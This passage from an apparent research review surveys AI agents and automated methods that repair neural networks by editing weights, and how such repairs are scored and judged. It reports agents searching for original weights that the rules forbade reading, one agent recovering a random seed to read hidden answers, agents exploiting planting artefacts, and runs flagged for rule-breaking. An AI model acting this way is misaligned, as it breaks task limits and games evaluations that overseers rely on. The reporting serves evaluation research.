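Weaker agents also wasted time on symptoms. They often suggested that the last layer was badly calibrated and needed refitting, which was right in at most 11% of cases for any model. Some of their edits raised the score on the visible examples but not on the hidden test examples.

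More time helped a lot. On nine of the networks, average recovery was as follows:

| Model | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% | 50% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 27% | 58% |

The two-hour attempts also allowed 1,000 test runs, compared with 50 in the 25-minute attempts. Faro and colleagues think time was the real limit, not the number of runs allowed, because agents typically used only 14 to 29 runs in 25 minutes. But in two hours agents typically used 93 to 303, so the extra time would probably have helped less if they had still been limited to 50. Either way, the main scores measure speed as well as ability, and an engineer with a broken network can usually wait longer than 25 minutes.

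Six of the models searched the computer for an undamaged copy of the network, one of them in 46% of its attempts. The computer had no such copy, and the rules forbade reading the original weights. Looking for the original would be right in ordinary maintenance.

### Clues that the planting leaves behind

An agent may also succeed because of how researchers planted the fault. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on two models that answer questions about images. The combined fault multiplied some rows of weights by unknown factors, added noise to others and reversed the signs of a few.

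The healthy weights had 16-bit precision but were stored in a 32-bit format, so the last 16 bits of each were zero. Multiplying weights and adding noise to them in 32-bit arithmetic put nonzero values in these bits. The agent noticed this difference without being told and used it to find the damaged weights.

The agent also used the clue to calculate the unknown factors. For example, multiplying a row of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 by 1.37 gives 0.3425, 0.685 and 1.0275. Trying different divisors until all three numbers are round again recovers the 1.37. In most attempts, the agent restored every rescaled weight exactly.

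Aluguvelly then rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits. This left the damage in place, and the damaged models gave the same answer to every test question as before, but the agent could no longer repair them:

| Model | Undamaged | Damaged | After repair | After repair of the rounded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 83.3% | 38.5% | 83.9% | 38.8% |
| LFM2-VL-450M | 75.0% | about 55% | 72.5% | 57.5% |

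In a further test, Aluguvelly changed each damaged weight in the rounded copies by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow. These changes did not affect the models' answers, but the agent went back to editing only damaged weights. This is strong evidence that it had relied on the extra digits to find them.

The rounded weights still contained some evidence of the damage. Multiplying whole numbers by 1.4 and rounding the results never gives 2, 5 or 9, and weights that have been rescaled and then rounded have similar gaps. The agent didn't look for these gaps in SmolVLM until a sentence in the prompt suggested comparing the relevant digits across rows. On six damaged copies, this hint led to an average gain of 19.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a sentence about an irrelevant property. In LFM2-VL, where the factors were larger, most attempts found the rescaled rows without a hint,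 but none found the noise.

Fine-tuning the damaged block of weights on the same six copies gained 36.5 points, though it restored none of the weights to their old values. An engineer who knows which block is damaged and only needs to recover accuracy would do better with fine-tuning. The agent's edits are more useful for learning what went wrong.

Swapping rows or columns leaves no extra digits or gaps, and the agent didn't find such swaps without help. The extra digits can't explain most of the repairs in the tests by Li and colleagues and Faro and colleagues, because moving a weight or reversing its sign adds no digits. Those tests could contain other clues, so it makes sense to check planted faults for accidental traces before using them as a test. Aluguvelly recommends that studies report the number format and include a rounded copy for comparison.

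Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found another leak. In early versions of some tasks, training had left part of a network's random starting weights unchanged. GPT-6 Astra tried 25 times to work out the random number generator's seed from these weights and succeeded 15 times. In one case it then regenerated the starting weights and read off the hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these results and rebuilt the tasks. The success rate on one task then fell from four in five to zero in five.

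### Language models and impossible repairs

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested five language models on 42 tasks. Thirteen are repairs, such as stopping a small language model from repeating itself or flattering its users, and the rest involve reading, writing or compressing networks and recognising impossible requests. The score also takes account of side effects and cost:

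score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit cost) × (1 − 0.1 × compute used)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and damage is the loss on tests of other abilities. The last two quantities run from 0 to 1, where 1 means using the whole budget. An edit that achieves 80% of the possible gain, lowers other abilities by 10% and uses half of each budget scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.58. The score therefore penalizes side effects much more than the size of the edit.

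Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40 on the repair tasks, and the other three models that attempted all of them scored 0.19 to 0.38. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.57 but didn't attempt the four tasks about reasoning loops, the problem that Astra had largely fixed in Qwen. Opus scored above zero on three of those four tasks, Sonnet 5.5 on one, and the other two models on none.

In five tasks, the agent had to judge whether an edit was impossible because the network had never learned the relevant ability. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. An agent may therefore spend a long time trying to unlock an ability the network never learned.

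These scores may be too low. An automatic check flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs as possibly breaking the rules. Flagged runs score zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had yet reviewed these. For half the tasks, the only known solution also uses methods or information that the agents didn't have, such as gradients.

### How planted faults differ from learned ones

A flipped kernel or shuffled layer is a realistic example of conversion damage but a poor model of a learned fault. Gradient descent changes many weights by different amounts, and there may be no simple operation that reverses those changes.

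Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani compared both kinds of repair in small networks. GPT-6 Astra passed all 59 repair tests in which the weights alone determined the right answer, but 25 of the 79 in which the repaired network had to work on real data that the agent couldn't see. All of its failed repairs were attempts to undo further training on wrongly labelled photographs of similar-looking pet breeds. The researchers planted this fault through the data, so an undamaged version of the network existed, but ordinary training caused the damage.

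The agent had to decide how large a correction to make, a choice that doesn't arise when repairing a flipped kernel. In the group of tasks with the most failures, it chose the size by judgement in all 43 tests, never ran the repaired network, and failed 31 times. Some of these failures were probably avoidable. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29 of 30 tests selected from the tasks on which GPT-6 Astra had done worst, compared with 13 for GPT-6 Astra. The selection exaggerates the difference, but GPT-6.2 Astra was the only one of the eight models tested that could undo the training on wrong labels.

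Opus fixed most of the flaws planted through training data in the clinical networks, so such flaws aren't always hard to repair. However, those networks were tiny and came with explicit rules.

Other researchers have had agents repair faults that nobody planted. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026) studied OmniLearned, a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Adding one faint photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum lowered the share of jets from W bosons (a type of particle) that the network recognised from 80% to 54%, although such a small change should hardly matter. Two of the training datasets had different minimum energies for recording particles, and the network had learned to use faint neutral particles as a sign of which dataset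 a jet came from.

Since there was no healthy original, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues set a target for the repaired network: the answers that OmniLearned gives when a program removes the faint particles from its input. The agent, again Claude Opus 5.5, could query the network 50 times. When it had only a description of the flaw, 33% of the difference from the target answers remained after the repair. This fell to 12% when the agent could see the target answers and to 8% when it also knew the cause. Each figure is the median of three runs.

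When the target answers were available, the repaired network recognised 79% of the W jets even with the extra photon. But most of the successful edits left the learned shortcut in place, adding a small detector for faint particles in an early layer and hiding those particles from the rest of the network. The researchers had traced most of the failure to one component in a later layer, and none of the edits worked mainly by changing it. They still consider the cause repaired, because a new output layer trained on the edited network to predict a jet's mass was no longer overly sensitive to faint photons.

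The results also varied between runs with the same prompt. The remaining error differed by up to a factor of three, and the number of changed weights ranged from 142 to about 10,000. Removing the faint particles before they reach the network worked better than any of the edits, so the best remedy in this case may be to change the surrounding software.

Adding a correction also worked for some natural failures of a robot. Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, had Claude Opus 5.5 edit Pi0.5, a network with 3.35 billion weights that controls robot arms, in a simulator. The agent looked for activations that accompany a recurring failure, such as a gripper hovering above a bell. It then rewired units that were almost never active, so that they would add a corrective movement in that situation. Each edit changed about 6,000 weights.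 Three of five worked on new scenes:

| Task | Success before | Success after | Scenes fixed | Scenes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer (200 scenes) | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell (300 scenes) | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket (505 scenes) | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |

Random edits of the same size made no consistent difference, and reversing the direction of the bell edit made the gripper hover more often, so the gains came from the corrective movements. But the hammer and basket edits broke almost one scene for every three they fixed, whereas exactly undoing a planted fault breaks nothing that worked before the damage.

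## Judging a repair, and why no method has become standard

After the edit that helped a robot hit a block with a hammer, the robot succeeded in 41 scenes where it had failed before, but failed in 13 where it had succeeded. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a new failure does, and on whether the robot would do as well in scenes that weren't used to make or choose the edit.

### An acceptance procedure

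The steps below combine checks from several studies:

1. Before starting, write down which failures the repair should correct and how many new mistakes of each kind are acceptable.
2. Split the data into one part for making the repair, one for choosing between versions of it, and one for the final test.
3. In the final test, use unseen cases of the same failure and a large sample of ordinary inputs. Count corrections and regressions separately.
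4. Test the repaired network on slightly disturbed inputs, and compare its errors across groups.
5. Put the simplest available fix through the same tests.
6. Repeat the tests after every later change to the model.

The second step matters because engineers usually try more than one repair. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes trying 66 combinations of settings to repair a classifier of car photographs at the Japanese company Fujitsu. Suppose that 66 repairs each have a 50% chance of correcting any given failure. If an engineer tests them all on the same 20 failures, the top scorer will probably correct at least 15, or 75%. On new failures, it would correct about half.

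The final test also needs enough failures to measure how often a repair works. Ishimoto and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, into 40,000 images for training, 10,000 for repair and 10,000 for testing. But each repair targeted one kind of mistake, and the test images contained only 8 to 42 examples of it. If a repair corrects 6 out of 8, its true repair rate could plausibly be from 41% to 93%.

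When a failure is rare, an engineer may have to generate more cases. One of the flaws Nusrat and Nusrat planted in their clinical networks appeared only when a measured volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Random requests rarely fell in this range, so the researchers generated 17,281 that did. They counted a repair as successful if the network got at most 5% of the affected requests wrong. They also recorded whether each new mistake was a missed warning or an unnecessary one, since a missed warning is usually worse.

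### Counting what the repair breaks

Studies don't all calculate the negative flip rate in the same way. It is usually the number of right answers that an update breaks, divided by the number of test inputs. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide instead by the number of answers that were right before the update. If a model had 800 right answers out of 1,000 and an update broke 40 of them, the rate would be 5% by their definition and 4% by the usual one. If the model had only 200 right answers and the update broke 40, the rates would be 20% and 4%.

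Sheng and Lu studied updates that replace one language model with a newer version. Like repairs, these updates can introduce errors where the old model was right. In one example, an older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey.

The regression rate can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested the effect of replacing the model behind a program that judges whether search results are relevant. After a switch from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8% with one way of prompting the model and 11.5% with another, so developers need to run the comparison with their own prompts.

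Nakagawa and colleagues point out that many customers are not software experts and may expect a repaired network, like repaired software, to still do everything it did correctly before. They say a company might promise that overall accuracy won't fall or, more strictly, that no correct answer in the repaired group will become wrong.

The researchers could meet only the weaker guarantee for photographs of partly hidden cars. They could meet both guarantees for cars seen from the front or back, but accuracy improved only a little. When they tried to prevent every regression on both the training and the test images, at most one repair was left. Under some settings, the supposed repair barely changed the network's weights.

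Regressions increased when Nakagawa and colleagues doubled the sample of correct answers that their search is meant to preserve. The search, like Arachne's, maximises a score that includes α times the share of those answers that survive. With α at 6 and a sample of 500, one regression lowers the score by 6/500, or 0.012. With a sample of 1,000, it lowers the score by only 0.006, so other gains can more easily outweigh it. An engineer who enlarges the sample should therefore consider raising α as well.

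### Robustness and fairness

Accuracy on ordinary inputs can hide two other kinds of damage. One is a loss of robustness, meaning small disturbances change the network's answers more easily. Researchers often measure this by running a program that alters each image very slightly to try to make the network misclassify it, and recording how often the program succeeds. They can also test more natural disturbances, such as fog, rain and camera noise.

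The other is a loss of fairness. Balayn and colleagues mention classifiers of skin moles that seemed to work well during development but were inaccurate for dark skin. A repair can cause a similar problem if it corrects errors in one group and adds them in another. A common measure compares how often two groups receive a positive answer, first among people who should receive one and then among people who shouldn't, and averages the two differences. If the rates are 90% and 80% in the first comparison and 10% and 16% in the second, the differences are 10 and 6 percentage points, and their average is 8.

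### Comparing with the simplest fix

A repair can pass all these tests and still not be worth using if an easier method works as well. Switching off Qwen's thinking mode gave most of the improvement on mathematics problems that Astra's edit did, and fine-tuning repaired two more of the clinical networks than Claude Opus 5.5 did. Any comparison should also include what each method needs, because the labelled requests used for fine-tuning in effect revealed where each flaw was.

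It is also useful to compare a repair with random changes, because if those work just as well, the diagnosis added nothing. For each of Opus's repairs, Nusrat and Nusrat made the same number of changes, of the same sizes, at random places in the network, and repeated this five times. *Repairing DNN Architecture*, the 2023 conference abstract about tools that change a network's design and training settings, reports that a random baseline was comparable to the existing tools and sometimes better.

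### Whether the repair lasts

Later fine-tuning can undo an edit, but the amount of damage is hard to predict. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage for 254 combinations of models, methods and settings. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J had an edit success rate of 99.1%. Full fine-tuning lowered it only to 98.7%, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered it to 84.5%. But after 100 edits with AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL's success rate fell from 97.2% to 18.0% with full fine-tuning and to 67.8% with LoRA.

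Researchers also disagree about how to protect an edit. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* recommends freezing the edited layer during later training, on the grounds that an edit is concentrated in one layer while the model probably spreads its original knowledge over several. But Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the other layers removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer. Until researchers resolve this, it is safest to keep the original failures as a permanent test set and run it after every update.

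### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

The broadest comparison of repair methods, by You and colleagues, covers 16 of the 36 published methods they found. They dropped one because it was too old and the other 19 because they couldn't reproduce them or adapt them to the test.

The comparison by You and colleagues used five image classifiers, from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits (MNIST) to a 249-layer one for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The other three classify faces (UTKFace) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR10S, a version in which some images have no colour). The researchers gave each method the same images for repair, chose the best repaired version on a second set, and measured the results on a third. They ran every method three times.

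In 17 of the 80 combinations of method and classifier, the method didn't run, didn't suit the network or data, or reduced accuracy by more than 10%. In the other 63, the averages were as follows:

| What the method changes | Methods tested | Errors corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network, by further training or weight adjustment | 6 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
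| Chosen layers | 2 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Chosen units or their weights | 8 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

Methods that changed the whole network corrected the most errors and also caused the most regressions. The figures for layers are the least certain, because they come from only two methods, neither of which worked on ImageNet.

Only 11 of the 63 repairs corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and 10 of those changed the whole network. This is a low standard, since a repair to a classifier that gets 500 images wrong would meet it by correcting 26 of them and introducing no more than 26 new errors.

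The results also got worse on harder tasks. Apricot trains extra copies of a network on different parts of the training data, then moves the original weights towards the weights of copies that classify a failing image correctly. On the digit classifier, it corrected over 70% of the errors. On CIFAR10S it corrected 2.62%, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

The image counts behind these percentages help explain the difference. The digit classifier made only about 105 errors on 5,000 test images, so correcting 70% of them meant fixing about 74, while about 20 correct answers became wrong. On CIFAR10S the classifier made 3,446 errors on 10,000 images. Apricot corrected about 90 of them, slightly more than on the digits, but broke about 133 correct answers. The network, the data and the number of errors all differed between the two cases, so the test doesn't show that size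 alone caused the decline.

Apricot was also slow, taking almost 14 hours on the small digit classifier and more than nine days on CIFAR-10. The two methods that repair chosen layers took less than five minutes in every case where they worked.

### When a third of the errors disappear and accuracy stays the same

Another method, Editable Training, trains a network to be easier to correct later. You et al. report that it fixed 36.49% of faults and introduced 12.39% new regressions. They don't say which classifier these figures describe, but only CIFAR10S fits. In their detailed results, the negative flip rate is 12.45% for CIFAR10S and 0.41% for the digit classifier, and the method failed on the other three classifiers.

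The 36.49% is a share of the wrong answers, and the 12.39% is a share of all 10,000 test images. The CIFAR10S classifier started with 65.54% accuracy, which gives approximately:

| | Right after the repair | Wrong after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right before (6,554) | 5,315 | 1,239 |
| Wrong before (3,446) | 1,257 | 2,189 |

The repair corrected about 1,257 answers and broke 1,239, a net gain of 18 images, or 0.18 percentage points. In tests by You and colleagues, accuracy was about 65.5% both before and after the repair, but nearly one in five previously correct answers became wrong. A company that looked only at accuracy would miss how different the network had become for its users.

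At the other extreme, a method called GenMuNN broke nothing on four of the five classifiers, but it didn't correct anything on them either.

### What else the repairs changed

No method did best on every measure. INNER, which adjusts units so that they respond to failing images more like they do to normal ones, improved fairness the most, reducing the difference between groups by 34% on the face classifier. But on the digit classifier, it raised the success rate of attacks by almost a quarter, to 99.7%. HUDD, which chooses images for retraining by clustering heatmaps, improved accuracy on CIFAR10S by 5% but made the networks less robust in every test. 3M-DNN, which repairs chosen layers, increased the difference between groups on the face classifier by 44%.

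You et al. also tried using the original and repaired networks together. The simplest way is to average their probabilities. Suppose the original network gives "dog" a 90% probability and "wolf" 10%, while the repaired one gives them 40% and 60%. The average for "dog" is 65%, so the original answer stands. Averaging protects correct answers that the original network gave confidently, but it can also restore a confident mistake that the repair had corrected.

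They tested five ways of combining the networks on five repaired classifiers. The example they present is Apricot's repair of the face classifier, where combining the networks reduced regressions, unfairness and vulnerability to attacks compared with the repaired network alone, and accuracy remained fairly high. They report similar trends for the other four. The disadvantages are that both networks have to process every input and the faulty one stays in use. You and colleagues acknowledge that combining the networks treats symptoms instead of causes.

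A developer could also use the old model only when the new one seems likely to be wrong where the old one was right. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could identify such cases in language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely did better than using the best one alone. A developer would have to test the signals on each new pair of models before relying on them.

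### Why engineers haven't settled on one method

You, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 developers from different fields for *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*. Several of these researchers also worked on the comparison of 16 methods, which draws on the interviews to give two reasons why industry doesn't use them. Developers lack confidence in the published results because each method comes with its own data and test, and they fear that a repair will damage robustness, fairness or answers that used to be right. The comparison's results suggest that both worries are reasonable.

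The tests differ so much that it is often impossible to say which of two methods is better. For example, Apricot's developers tested it only on CIFAR-10, and GenMuNN's tested it only on MNIST. The tests differ even more between methods for image classifiers and methods for language models. Ishimoto and colleagues didn't compare their method with ROME because ROME inserts one known fact and its tests use rewordings of the same prompt, whereas their method starts from a set of misclassified images and is tested on new ones. To compare the two, they would have had to redefine what an edit is.

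Some studies also fail to keep repair data separate from test data. According to a paper by You and colleagues, which cites the papers on FSGMix and DeepRepair, certain studies used part of the test set to make the repair or to choose the best version. The FSGMix test used different images from the same test set for repair and scoring, which is a milder problem than scoring a repair on the images used to make it. These results still have some value, but they are hard to compare with those of stricter studies.

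Many methods also work only on certain networks, so an engineer can't adopt one as a standard tool and expect it to work on the next network. REASSURE needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before. VERE can repair a fully connected layer only if the layer has as many outputs as inputs. In the car project, Fujitsu hadn't kept the training history that NeuRecover needs, so Nakagawa and colleagues had to use a simplified version.

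Even a tool that worked everywhere would have to suit different aims. You et al. recommend HUDD or FSGMix for preserving overall accuracy, and Apricot or Editable Training for correcting many errors in a small network if there is enough time. For large networks, they suggest fine-tuning methods such as FSGMix and DeepRepair. Nakagawa et al. add that automatic methods usually weight every corrected image equally, so they favour failures that are common or easy to repair. These may not include the failure a company most needs to correct.

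Developers can also train the network further or replace it. Nakagawa and colleagues say that a fix usually involves retraining. Retraining requires suitable data and doesn't always correct the intended fault, but it works with almost any network, and developers already have the software for it. In the comparison, methods based on fine-tuning or retraining did relatively well on ImageNet, while Arachne's search corrected 0.34% of the errors.

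A developer may also replace a model before the benefits of a careful repair have justified the work. Google released versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Gemini Flash within three and a half months in 2026, and an edit to one version's weights doesn't carry over automatically to the next. Repair is more attractive when a developer can't retrain the model, or when users depend on its existing answers.

Some practitioners don't want one tool for everything. An interviewee in the preliminary study by Zohra and Johnson argued that the more an integrated tool tries to do, the more assumptions it must make, and the sooner one of them will be wrong. Another thought such a tool would be hard to maintain as data and applications change. They preferred separate tools they could combine. A third complained that tutorials teach people how to build a network but not what can go wrong or how to debug it. Poor teaching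 may therefore also slow the spread of better methods.

Agreeing on how to test a repair would probably be easier than agreeing on how to make one. According to Nusrat and Nusrat, a radiotherapy department commissions a machine learning model much as it would a treatment planning system, by running it on cases with known answers and comparing the results. The same test can judge a network that someone has fine-tuned, edited or replaced. It works only if the cases represent those the network will be used on, which was not true of the training data that hid the jawbone flaw in the clinical networks.
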